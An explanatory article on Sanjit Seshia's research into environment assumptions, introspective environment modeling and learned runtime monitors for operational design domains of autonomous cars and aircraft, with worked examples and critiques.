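# Sanjit Seshia on environment assumptions and learned operational design domains

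## Why does a safety guarantee need stated assumptions about the environment?

Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, works on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as its designers require. Since 2016 he has argued that a safety proof for a self-driving car or a drone holds only under assumptions about the machine's surroundings, and that engineers should state those assumptions, use algorithms to derive them, and have the machine check them while it runs.

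The *system* is what is being studied, such as a car and the software that drives it. Its *environment* is everything outside it that affects it through its sensors or is affected by its actions. Sensors include cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Actuators, such as the brakes and steering, turn the software's decisions into motion. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do, such as "never collide". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a question with three inputs: a model of the system S, a model of the environment E, and the specification Φ. The question is whether S satisfies Φ in E. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it typically also returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system in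 which Φ fails.

The environment is one of the inputs, so a yes is always a conditional yes. Write A for an environment assumption, a condition on the environment under which the system meets its specification. What the proof establishes is then

A ⇒ Φ

or in words: if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds. By the ordinary logic of "if", this statement stays true when A is false. It is just no longer of any use to the passengers. Jeannette Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives the same reason for writing the environment into the formula at all: it makes explicit the assumptions under which the verification takes place.

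Testing a car, like proving things about it, relies on assumptions about its environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper co-written by Seshia, gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One may conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as it stays in the same operating conditions. But if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, that conclusion may no longer be true, even though the software is the same and the test record is still accurate. The conclusion depended on other drivers behaving as they did during the tests, and nobody was checking that assumption because nobody had written it down.

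Without any assumptions about the environment, a car can't be proved safe. Assuming an empty road makes the proof easy, but the guarantee then doesn't cover driving in town. Assuming that no collision will occur makes the proof trivial. Useful assumptions are weak enough to hold on most real roads, strong enough to make the proof possible, and about things the car can observe in time to respond.

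### Device drivers and rush-hour traffic

For some systems, the environment assumption is easy to write. A device driver, the software an operating system uses to control a printer or a disk, interacts with its environment through a well-defined interface. The verifier doesn't need to know what the rest of the computer will do. It can let the environment do anything the interface permits, in any order, and search for a sequence that makes the driver fail. This model is "over-approximate", meaning that it includes more behaviour than can really occur. That is harmless here, because a driver that works correctly under every permitted sequence also works correctly under the real ones.

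Rush-hour traffic has no such interface. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that anyone could even define all the variables a model of it would need. Over-approximation doesn't help either. If the model lets every nearby car do anything, some car can always swerve into the autonomous one, so the verifier reports many crashes that no actual driver would cause, and engineers can't learn much from them.

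In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) divides the designer's ignorance about the environment into three kinds. The mildest is uncertainty about *parameters*, where the designer knows which quantities matter and the equations by which they change, but not some of the numbers in those equations. For example, the designer of a car that follows a lorry on a wet road knows the physics of braking but not how much grip the road has. Engineers have standard methods for estimating such a number, or a range for it, from data.

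Uncertainty about *dynamics* is harder to handle. Suppose the autonomous car is passing a line of five slower cars in the next lane, and its LiDAR measures the position and speed of each. The designer knows the variables but has no equation, even one with parameters to be estimated from data, for when one of those cars will pull out. The designer can try to learn a model of human drivers from recorded behaviour, as Seshia's group has done with people in driving simulators. But the model's accuracy depends on the features the designer chose and the quality of the data, and any error in the model carries over to any proof that uses it.

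Uncertainty about *variables* is worse still, because the designer does not know what is in the environment. There might be a child behind a parked van or a mattress in the road. The specification "Keep a positive distance from every object" refers to a set of objects that nobody can list in advance, so no onboard program can check it as written. Over-approximation also fails, because the designer cannot let a variable range over all its values without knowing what the variable is.

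These difficulties are why the 2016 paper puts environment modelling first among five challenges for what it calls Verified AI. (The others are writing specifications, modelling systems that learn, building fast enough proof and testing engines, and designing systems to be correct from the start.) The paper proposes examining the system to find out what it needs from the world, instead of modelling the world first and then checking the system against the model. The resulting assumptions should be sufficient for Φ, efficient to monitor and, where a human operator is involved, simple enough to explain. Ideally they would also be as weak as possible, though the paper concedes that the other requirements may force a stronger assumption. It claims feasibility only "in simple cases". Seshia's 2019 paper turns the proposal into a formal problem called introspective environment modeling (IEM).

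### What happens when the assumption fails

Engineers use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions that a guarantee covers. These are the conditions under which a system or component can be used without endangering safety, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 45 miles per hour. The term comes from the car industry. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that the European aviation regulator EASA has since adapted it to single learned components inside a larger system. EASA's version concerns the conditions in which a component functions as intended, and leaving those conditions is not necessarily dangerous in itself.

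In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) point out that verification guarantees safety only inside the ODD. Cars do leave their ODDs, for example when rain starts or the road runs into a building site, so they also need a runtime monitor and a fail-safe controller. A *runtime monitor* is a program that reads observations while the system runs and raises an alarm when safety is in doubt. A *fail-safe controller* is a slower or simpler controller, trusted to be safe, that takes over after an alarm. It might stop the car at the roadside, and Fremont and colleagues allow it to break a lesser rule in doing so, for instance by parking in a no-parking zone. A human driver or a remote operator can also serve as the fallback. The usual arrangement for switching between the main controller and the trusted one is called Simplex.

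The safety claim now has three parts. The main controller is safe while A holds, the monitor raises the alarm in time when A is about to fail, and the fail-safe controller can still keep the car safe from that moment. Each part needs its own argument. An alarm half a second before impact comes too late to be useful. A monitor that raises an alarm every few minutes is not much more useful, and Fremont and colleagues count keeping false-alarm rates low among the main difficulties.

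Dario and colleagues, who study how an aircraft's camera system detects a runway, question whether there is an ODD to monitor. They observe that in most cases engineers use machine learning because they cannot specify the operating domain well. A network can learn from examples without a full specification. If so, asking engineers for the ODD of a learned component means asking for the specification they couldn't write when they chose machine learning.

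Seshia grants the premise in his 2019 paper, noting that designers often use machine learning to cope with such complexity. He replies that one can derive and monitor an assumption about the environment without modelling the environment itself. In the example of the five slower cars, the autonomous car does not need to know why or when a driver might pull out. It only needs to check, every few milliseconds, that the two cars within its braking distance are drifting sideways at less than certain speeds, 1 metre per second for one and 0.5 for the other. The remaining three are too far ahead to matter. Designers do need to model the sensors, but Seshia expects this to be easier because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

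This seems right for unknown dynamics but less convincing for unknown variables. An object that no sensor registers cannot violate an assumption about sensor readings, and the lane example works partly because Seshia stipulates a perfect LiDAR that covers the whole scene. Also, when a neural network does the sensing, "sideways speed" is itself the output of a learned component that may be wrong. Dario and colleagues note that monitors of operating conditions can miss such failures, which happen inside the ODD. Seshia's later work with Hazem Torfah addresses black-box components by learning monitors from simulation.

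### Contracts between components

Assumptions can also apply to the parts of a system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Seshia co-wrote, presents a tool for this. The tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing a probability distribution over scenes, such as traffic situations, from which a simulator can draw tests. The user splits the system into components and gives each a *contract*, which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. A run of the system satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails, so each contract has the same form, A ⇒ Φ, but applies to a single component.

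The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking. The perception system must report the distance to the car ahead to within a set error. The controller must brake fully whenever the reported distance falls below a danger threshold. The brakes, at full force, must slow the car by a given amount. None of these contracts refers to collisions, but together they imply that the car keeps its distance. Chaining contracts weakens the guarantee because the chances of failure add up. If one contract holds in at least 99 percent of runs and another in at least 96 percent, the tool can guarantee only that both hold in at least 95 percent.

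Stated assumptions prove useful in the perception contract. The car has three distance sensors, and the system takes the median of their readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera, which relies on machine learning, has no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both within their error bounds, the median provably is too, whatever the camera reports. Both makers' conditions hold in 35 percent of the scenes in the example, so the tool skips those scenes and runs all its tests on the other 65 percent.

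Using the manufacturers' guarantees, Vin and colleagues could show after eight hours of simulation, with 99.8 percent confidence, that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 percent. Without those guarantees, eight hours of simulation gave a minimum of 91.55 percent, which was lower than the result from fifteen minutes of testing with them.

Neither figure is good enough to put a car on the road, and the authors call the example simplified. The final figure also depends on several assumptions. The authors take the manufacturers' guarantees on trust. They also assume that full braking works as described in at least 99 percent of cases, which caps the final figure at 99 percent however long the tests run. The result applies only to the simulated car, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The tool records all this by printing an assurance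 case, a structured argument that traces the final figure back to each proof, test and assumption, so that an engineer who learns of a faulty radar can find out which conclusions to withdraw.

As proofs become easier to write, more of the remaining work and risk lies in the assumptions. The authors wrote the proofs for the braking example by hand, which took significant time. For a second example of similar complexity, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean verified them, but it cannot check whether the radar maker's claims are true.

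### Is a proof only as good as its world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues would extend the approach from vehicles to AI systems in general. They ask for a safety specification, a verifier and a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The model must be detailed enough to express the specification. It must also represent its own uncertainty and the range of conditions in which it applies, so they want its relevant parts open to audit or run-time monitoring. They grade such models from level 0, where the assumptions stay implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. Level 3 covers causal models that human experts have fully audited.

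The best published case against this is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that proofs are about symbol systems and that the world is not one. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions, so a perfect proof would not reduce the other 80 percent. Dickson then discusses autonomous cars, quoting Seshia's own account of the obstacles, and concludes that we can at best have guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

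Seshia's experiments give this some support. Fremont and colleagues describe over 1,000 simulated tests of an autonomous car meeting a hesitant pedestrian, some of which they repeated on a track with a real car and a dummy. The simulator predicted the danger well enough, since several of the track runs were unsafe and there was one collision. But the real car's paths differed significantly from the simulated ones.

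Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, answered Dickson that engineers should design systems to be verifiably safe instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. That helps with the machine but does little to address the pedestrian's behavior. The position paper argues more generally that *every* strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

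An explicit assumption can still be false. By the paper's calculation, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed figure drops to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps, which is under two minutes at ten steps a second. Dickson's "short periods" are therefore very short, unless an onboard monitor detects when the model no longer fits and switches to a controller that does not depend on it.

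## How does introspective environment modeling derive the assumptions?

An onboard monitor needs an exact formula to check. In his 2019 paper, Seshia defines what such a formula must achieve, works out one by hand for a car on a highway, and gives an algorithm that computes one for a much simpler road.

### The formal problem

At each short time step Δ, the system S takes in sensor readings y, moves to a new internal state x and sends commands z to its actuators. The designer knows all of this. The designer also supplies a *sensor model* Σ in place of a model of the environment. Σ is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment. A sequence in which a lorry jumps fifty metres sideways between two LiDAR sweeps would not be in Σ. An environment is consistent with Σ if it produces only sequences in Σ.

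The true requirement, Φ\*, is to keep a positive distance from every object. Since no onboard program can check that, the designer replaces it with a specification Φ that refers only to x, y and z. On the highway, Φ covers the objects that the sensors detect at the moment, over the next τ seconds. The problem is then to find an environment assumption Ψ, also about x, y and z, such that S satisfies

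Ψ ⇒ Φ

in every environment consistent with Σ.

This protects the passengers only if Φ implies Φ\*. Seshia states that implication as a proposition, but it is a condition that whoever writes Φ must ensure. He also describes Φ as weaker than Φ\*, since it leaves out undetected objects and the more distant future. A weaker property can imply a stronger one only where the omissions make no difference. They make none in the highway example, because the perfect LiDAR, with its range of 300 metres, leaves no object undetected and Seshia claims safety only for the next τ seconds. If an object were hidden, Φ would no longer imply Φ\*, and the search for Ψ wouldn't fix this because it aims only to ensure Φ.

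As stated so far, the problem has two useless solutions. One is Ψ = false, which would make the monitor sound its alarm all the time. The other is Ψ = Φ, in effect the assumption that no collision will occur, which would make it report the crash as it happens. Seshia therefore also requires Ψ to be as weak as possible, which excludes false, and to fail well before Φ does, which excludes Φ. The time and memory needed to check Ψ should grow more slowly than the length of the run, and ideally not grow at all.

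There is a trade-off between making Ψ weak and getting an early warning from it. For the alarm to come while there is still time to act, Ψ must fail when a collision is possible but not yet certain. Sometimes the other driver then steers back, and the alarm was false. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, ask that an assumption be "permissive", meaning that it rules out no run in which the specification holds. An assumption that gives useful early warning can't be permissive in this sense. Some false alarms are therefore unavoidable in the problem as Seshia poses it, and the aim can only be to keep them few.

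### Sideways speeds on the highway

The autonomous car travels at 20 metres per second past the line of slower cars. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide. If everyone drives in the middle of their lane, each car has half a metre between its side and the lane marking, so a slower car has to drift 1 metre sideways before it can touch the autonomous car.

Seshia takes the braking distance to be 40 metres and the time to stop to be 2 seconds, and sets τ to 2 seconds accordingly. A car drifting at less than 0.5 metres per second can't cross a 1-metre gap in 2 seconds, which gives the limit for car B. The limit for car A is 1 metre per second, which corresponds to a single second. The paper doesn't give the cars' distances, but both limits come out right if A is 20 metres ahead and B is 40, since the autonomous car covers those distances in one and two seconds. In temporal logic, the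 assumption reads

G[0,Δ] (v_A < 1 ∧ v_B < 0.5)

where G means "always", the brackets give the period it applies to, and v is sideways speed. The period is one sampling interval.

But the stopping time doesn't fit the braking distance. The car covers 40 metres in 2 seconds only if it doesn't brake. If it brakes evenly from 20 metres per second to a standstill, it averages 10 metres per second and needs 4 seconds. (Stopping in 2 seconds would require a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, slightly more than gravity, and the car would travel only 20 metres.) Because B then has 4 seconds to cross the gap, its limit drops to about 0.25 metres per second.

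The difference could cause a crash. If car B is 35 metres ahead and drifts at 0.45 metres per second, which the published limit allows, it enters the autonomous car's path after 2.2 seconds. The autonomous car, braking from the start, gets there after 2.6 seconds and is still doing 7 metres per second. This calculation ignores car B's forward motion, for which the paper gives no figure.

This is a reconstruction, and Seshia offers the example only as an illustration. Still, the mistake shows that assumptions about the machine need stating and checking too. It concerns the car's own brakes, not other drivers, so a monitor of sideways speeds would never catch it. The formal problem takes S as given, so any error in the description of S carries over into Ψ. Worn brake pads would have the same effect as the wrong stopping time.

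### A game against the traffic

Seshia finds this kind of reasoning tedious even for such a small example, and wants an algorithm to do it. He presents one from *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014), which he co-wrote with Li, Sadigh and others, and in which the fallback is a human driver. The algorithm designs the controller and the assumption together rather than analysing a finished car. Seshia and colleagues had suggested that this might be easier than extracting assumptions afterwards. The designer writes the specification in linear temporal logic, using operators such as G and X ("at the next step"), and divides the world into finitely many states.

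The algorithm models the design as a game. At each turn, the environment sets the sensor readings and the controller responds. The controller wins if it meets the specification whatever readings the environment sets.

The algorithm first tests whether a winning controller exists. This test can be impractically slow for temporal logic in general, so Li and colleagues restrict specifications to a fragment called GR(1), for which the test takes polynomial time. If a winning controller exists, no assumption is needed and Ψ is "true".

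Usually the controller has no winning strategy, because the other cars in the game can behave as badly as the rules permit. The environment then has a *counterstrategy*, which *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) defines as a strategy that can falsify the specification however the system plays. The algorithm computes a counterstrategy and represents it as a graph. Each node is a situation, and each edge is a move by the environment followed by a legal reply from the controller.

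Failures appear in this graph as dead ends or loops. At a dead end, the controller has no legal reply, so something forbidden happens, such as a collision. In a loop, the environment can keep the game cycling forever, so the controller never achieves something it should eventually bring about. The algorithm shrinks each loop, or more precisely each set of nodes that can all reach one another, to a single node. In the condensed graph, every path runs from a starting position towards a failure.

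Next, the algorithm looks for a *cut*, a set of edges whose removal separates the starting positions from all the failures. Removing an edge amounts to assuming that the environment will not make that move in that situation. Each edge in the cut therefore becomes a formula

G(a → ¬X b)

or in words: whenever the situation is a, the environment's next move is not b. Ψ is the conjunction of these formulas. Checking it is cheap, since the monitor only has to compare the present step with the one before. To get early warning, the algorithm deletes every node within T − 1 steps of a failure before it looks for a cut, which forces the cut to lie at least T steps ahead of any failure.

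There are usually many such cuts, and the algorithm takes the one with the lowest total weight. An edge that leads straight into a failure has weight 1. Any other edge has the weight

penalty × (steps to the nearest failure) / (number of moves open to the environment)

where the designer sets the penalty so that the result stays below 1. Dividing by the number of moves reflects a simplifying assumption that the environment chooses among its moves at random, so that any particular bad move is less likely when there are many. Multiplying by the distance to failure reflects the cost of an early handover, after which the human has to drive for longer.

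The minimum-weight cut is easy to compute, but it depends on the weights, so it is not necessarily the logically weakest assumption. Anand and colleagues point out that an earlier method that requires minimal assumptions has to solve an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. Their method drops this requirement, and its running time grows with at most the fourth power of the number of positions in the game.

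Finally, the algorithm adds Ψ to the specification, builds a controller for the amended specification, and builds a monitor that calls the driver as soon as Ψ fails. Li and colleagues prove that the monitor calls the driver at least T steps before any failure and that the controller operates correctly until then. The theorem assumes that no failure occurs within T steps of the start, since that would leave too little time for the warning. If the environment has several counterstrategies, the procedure must handle them one at a time.

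T has to be long enough for a person to react, which Li and colleagues put at 1 to 2.5 seconds for drivers. If the car samples its sensors every 5 milliseconds, as it might in the highway example, T is 200 to 500 steps. Their worked example uses a T of 1.

### Three cars on ten squares

The example has two lanes of five squares each, with odd numbers in one lane and even numbers in the other. The autonomous car A starts on square 4, behind car B on square 6. Car C is further back in the other lane, on square 1. At each step, A and C can advance by up to two squares and B by one. Car A can see two squares ahead unless another car blocks its view. It must not hit anything and must keep B in sight.

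No controller can guarantee this. Suppose A moves up to 6 while B moves to 8 and C to 5, right beside A. Then B moves on to 10 and C cuts in on 8. Now C blocks A's path and view, and A has lost B. Staying on 4 wouldn't have helped, because C can also force a failure in one step from there.

For T = 1, the algorithm returns an assumption with three parts. One of them is

G((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X(p_B = 8 ∧ p_C = 5))

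where p is a car's position. This forbids the environment from going straight from the opening position into the trap just described. The other two parts have the same left-hand side. They forbid B from staying on 6 while C moves to 3, and B from staying on 6 while C moves to 5. The paper doesn't explain these, but both positions are one ordinary move short of having B on 8 and C on 5. If any of the three moves occurs, the monitor calls the driver at least one step before A can lose sight of B.

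The guarantee holds, but the assumption rules out some ordinary traffic. Suppose B and C keep to their lanes and C drives forward. At the first step, B may stay or advance by one square and C may advance by one or two, which gives four combinations. Three of them break the assumption. The driver would then have to take over even though nobody has done anything unusual, because a sufficiently hostile C could go on to cut in. This is the problem of over-approximation again, since the game is against a worst-case opponent.

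### Winning by breaking the assumption

A controller can also satisfy "Ψ implies Φ" by making Ψ fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the club's owners a win if no player gets injured. Late in a match that is going badly, the coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. To exclude such solutions, Anand and colleagues require that the environment be able to fulfil the assumption whatever the system does.

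The formulas that Li and colleagues use offer some protection, since each one restricts only the environment's next move. But several restrictions together can be impossible for the environment to satisfy, as in the smallest example in their paper. The system has one on/off input and one on/off output. The output must be off whenever the input is off, and it must also come on again and again forever. The designer has already assumed that the input will go *off* again and again. The environment wins by keeping the input off permanently, and to block this, Li and colleagues add a restriction that forbids the input from being off at any step after the first. No environment can satisfy both this restriction and the designer's assumption, so the amended specification holds only because its assumptions can never be met. A monitor would report a violation the first time the input went off after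 the first step, even though the designer expected it to go off. A test for contradictions between the old and new assumptions would catch this case.

Bloem and colleagues also ask what the system does once the assumption has failed. Their example is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the implication is already true, so the system may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. Seshia wants S to fall back on a core safety specification at that point, but the algorithm doesn't construct that behaviour and leaves it to the human driver.

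### From squares to real sensors

Seshia lists three limits of the method: it is hard to scale, it needs discrete states, and its model of the sensors is highly simplified.

The algorithm scales poorly because it builds the graph node by node. Three cars on ten squares can have at most 720 arrangements. The six cars of the highway example on a road of 100 squares could have more than 850 billion, not counting differences in speed. Seshia expects larger problems to need symbolic methods, which describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them.

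Other researchers have moved beyond discrete states. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) presents an algorithm that infers assumptions in signal temporal logic, which can describe continuous quantities changing over time. In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021), Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues learn assumptions that contain arithmetic over several variables, and test their method on models from Lockheed Martin and on part of a satellite control system. They report a trade-off between soundness and informativeness, and let the user decide which to favour.

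Sensors are the most serious gap, because in the formal problem Σ is the only link between the car and the world. Other work has the same gap. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems and labelled each by subject. Only 8.5 percent of the labels concerned sensing or perception, against 53.8 percent for modelling. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

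In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), again including Seshia, address the problem for perception software such as neural networks. They build a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in for the perception software that gives, for each true state, a range of readings the software might return. At first the surrogate treats perception as perfect. The method designs a controller for the surrogate and runs it in a full simulator, where a search program looks for unsafe runs. It collects the perception errors from those runs, clusters them and fits upper and lower bounds to each cluster. It then designs a new controller that tolerates errors within the bounds, and repeats this until the search finds no more unsafe runs.

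They first tried this on lane keeping. The controller steers by adding two terms, one for the car's angle to the road, measured by compass and map, and one for its distance from the lane centre, estimated from a camera. The first controller gave the distance term 1.6 times the weight of the angle term. Just 11 unsafe runs, of a kind that had not appeared in random simulation, showed that the camera estimate became unreliable away from the centre. In the final controller, the distance term had only 0.16 times the weight of the angle term.

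In the other test, a car has to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind, and a neural network estimates the distance to the cones. The first controller relied on any estimate below 25 metres. The search found cases where the network estimated less than 25 metres although the cones were much further away, and the car slowed so sharply that the one behind hit it. A second round showed that the network also did badly when a broken-down car near the cones was a similar colour. After 40 unsafe runs, the controller relied only on estimates below 16.5 metres.

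These results improve on the perfect sensor by replacing it with a fallible one, but the surrogate falls short of the Σ that the formal problem requires. Σ must contain *every* sequence of readings the sensors could produce, whereas the surrogate contains errors that the search happened to find. It assumes zero error outside the clusters, where there is the least evidence. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find an unsafe run doesn't always mean there is none, and that an expert has to choose the surrogate's variables. Their method also produces a more robust controller rather than an assumption to monitor.

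In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive an assumption and get a proof by placing no trust in the network. In their example, an airliner steers along a taxiway using a network's estimates of its position and heading. They let these estimates be arbitrarily wrong and compute the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that keeps the plane on the taxiway. The condition allows harmless mistakes. For example, if the plane is centred and pointing straight ahead, the network may report that it is left of centre and pointing right, because the controller goes straight in both cases.

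The monitor reads only the network's outputs, so it doesn't need the plane's true position. It is also small, with 301 states for 303 possible outputs, and a laptop computed it in 82 seconds. The drawback of distrusting the network is that the probability of an alarm tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, which Păsăreanu and colleagues found using error rates measured on 11,108 images. The method still requires a model of the controller and of the plane's motion, divided into discrete states as in Seshia's example.

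## How can an operational design domain be learned for a black-box system?

Păsăreanu and colleagues place no trust in the network because they see no feasible way to check it formally. The network is too complex, and the camera and the random conditions it works in are too hard to describe mathematically. An engineer can still run the network thousands of times in a simulator and record when things go wrong. Hazem Torfah, Seshia and others at Berkeley do this, treating the network as a black box, judged only by its inputs and outputs, and using a learning algorithm to find which conditions come before a failure. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) presents such a framework and tries it on an autonomous driving task.

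Unlike introspective environment modeling, learning from simulation requires a model of the environment. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, a tutorial that Seshia co-wrote, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that one cannot easily describe scenarios to simulate when the objects in the environment are substantially unknown, and that work on the introspective approach is still at a very preliminary stage. Learning from simulation suits a designer who can list what the machine will encounter but can't predict how the network will react.

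### Which observations belong to the domain?

Torfah, Seshia and others gave the ODD a formal definition in 2022. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, restates it. An ODD consists of a set of observable signals, a mapping *obs* that turns a full run of the system into a sequence of observations, and a prediction horizon d, which is the number of time steps the monitor must look ahead. An observation sequence σ belongs to the ODD if

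for every run τ with obs(τ) = σ, and every continuation τ′ of d steps, the run τ followed by τ′ satisfies Φ.

In the thesis's formula, τ′ can be any sequence of inputs and outputs. The formula makes sense only if τ′ is something the system could actually do next, since otherwise an impossible swerve into a wall would exclude almost every σ.

The first "every" covers what the monitor can't observe. A street with a child behind a parked van and the same street without the child may produce identical observations, and σ belongs to the ODD only if the car is safe in both. The second "every" covers the future. If even one of a thousand possible continuations ends in a crash, σ is outside the ODD.

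Cluitmans points out that a monitor which follows this definition must raise an alarm even if only 0.1 percent of continuations are bad, and that letting the car drive on might be acceptable in practice. The reason for the strict rule, though, is that the same decision comes up at every step, and small risks add up.

The monitor is a function that takes the last l observations and returns 1 for "inside" or 0 for "alarm". A perfect monitor would return 1 for exactly the sequences in the ODD. Finding it would require examining every possible run, so in practice engineers approximate it.

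### What the monitor may look at

A simulator provides the exact position of every object and the true state of the road. A monitor that relied on this information would do very well in simulation but could not be used in a real car, where the information is unavailable. Torfah and colleagues therefore place a "mapper" between the simulator and the monitor. It removes every signal that the real machine could not observe or should not rely on. For an aircraft that steers by camera, they suggest giving the monitor the weather and the time of day, but not the camera images or the network's output. By contrast, the monitor used by Păsăreanu and colleagues reads only the network's output. The mapper can also compute new signals from the history, such as the recent change in the aircraft's heading.

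Giving the monitor fewer signals makes the ODD smaller, because more runs produce the same readings, and one dangerous run among them excludes them all. If the network fails at noon and the monitor's readings are the same at noon and midnight, the ODD must exclude both.

### From simulated runs to a monitor

The loop starts with a program in Scenic, the language for describing distributions over scenes. The program for the taxiing aircraft is about a dozen lines long. It picks a time between 6 am and 6 pm, makes it rain in a third of the runs, allows only certain types of cloud when it rains, and puts the plane up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.

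VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from the same group, draws scenes from this program, runs them in a simulator such as X-Plane (for aircraft) or CARLA (for cars), and checks each run against the specification. It can also search for failures, using a version of temporal logic that returns a number instead of true or false. For "always stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle", the number is the smallest distance during the run minus 5. A run that scores 0.2 came close to a violation, so the search tries similar scenes next.

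The method then cuts the runs into windows of l observations and labels each window by what happened over the following d steps. Windows may start anywhere in a run, so that the monitor doesn't depend on the initial situation or on events far in the past.

Each label records only one continuation, but the definition refers to all of them. If one continuation in a thousand contains a violation, a hundred simulations from the same situation will show no violation about 90 percent of the time. When identical windows have different labels, the engineer can mark them all as unsafe, which is closest to the definition, or average the labels. Torfah and colleagues warn that marking them all as unsafe produces very conservative monitors that perform poorly on noisy data.

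A learning algorithm then fits a classifier to the labelled windows. Torfah and colleagues favour decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions such as "Is it after noon?", because an engineer can read them. They argue that a monitor that never missed a danger would raise so many false alarms that people would start to disregard them. They therefore accept some missed alarms as well as false ones, but give missed alarms more weight, because a missed alarm can end in a crash while a false one usually means only some time under the fail-safe controller.

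The weight determines how cautious the monitor is. If a missed alarm counts w times as much as a false one, and the probability of a violation is p, then raising the alarm is the better choice whenever

p > 1 / (1 + w)

With a weight of 99, the monitor should raise the alarm at a 1 percent risk. Cluitmans's case of 0.1 percent requires a weight of 999. The formal definition allows no risk, which corresponds to an infinite weight.

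Finally, the engineer switches the monitor on in the simulator, collects its errors as counterexamples, adds them to the training data and trains a new classifier. The engineer repeats these steps until the monitor is good enough or stops improving. Missed alarms are easy to spot because they end in a violation. False alarms are harder to spot because a car that brakes in time doesn't crash, whether or not the alarm was justified. To identify them, Torfah and colleagues propose running the system with and without the monitor. Cluitmans couldn't do this because the simulated driver's random choices differed once the car had braked, so Cluitmans counted all alarms instead.

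### How many runs does a test need?

The test measures an error rate on a sample of runs, and the true rate may be different. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the difference. To estimate an error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most q of being further off, it is enough to have

n = ln(2/q) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For 99 percent confidence, q is 0.01. An estimate to within 0.05 then takes about 1,060 runs, and one to within 0.01 takes about 26,500. The number doesn't depend on how complicated the network or the traffic is, which is why the method works for a black box.

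The runs must be independent, and the monitor must not have been trained on them. Windows from the same run overlap, so 1,060 windows from five runs are not independent. If an engineer retrains the monitor 50 times and wants all 50 estimates to be within 0.05 of the true values with 99 percent confidence overall, each round needs about 1,840 fresh runs.

Above all, the bound holds only for the distribution that produced the runs. In the taxiing program it rains a third of the time, and the monitor's error rate could be quite different at a wetter airport. The program never generates snow, so its runs provide no information about snow, however many there are. Runs from VerifAI's search for failures can't be used to compute the bound either, because the search favors dangerous scenes.

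### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for a US military research programme. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the plane's distance from the runway centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how VerifAI helped find, explain and repair TaxiNet's failures. Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) give the figures in their tutorial slides. The plane was supposed to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but it strayed further in 45 percent of about 4,000 simulations and left the runway in 9 percent. One cause was the plane's own shadow, which led to errors in the network's estimates at certain times of day. After the network was retrained on a new image set, the same size as the original, the figures fell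 to 17 percent and 0.6 percent.

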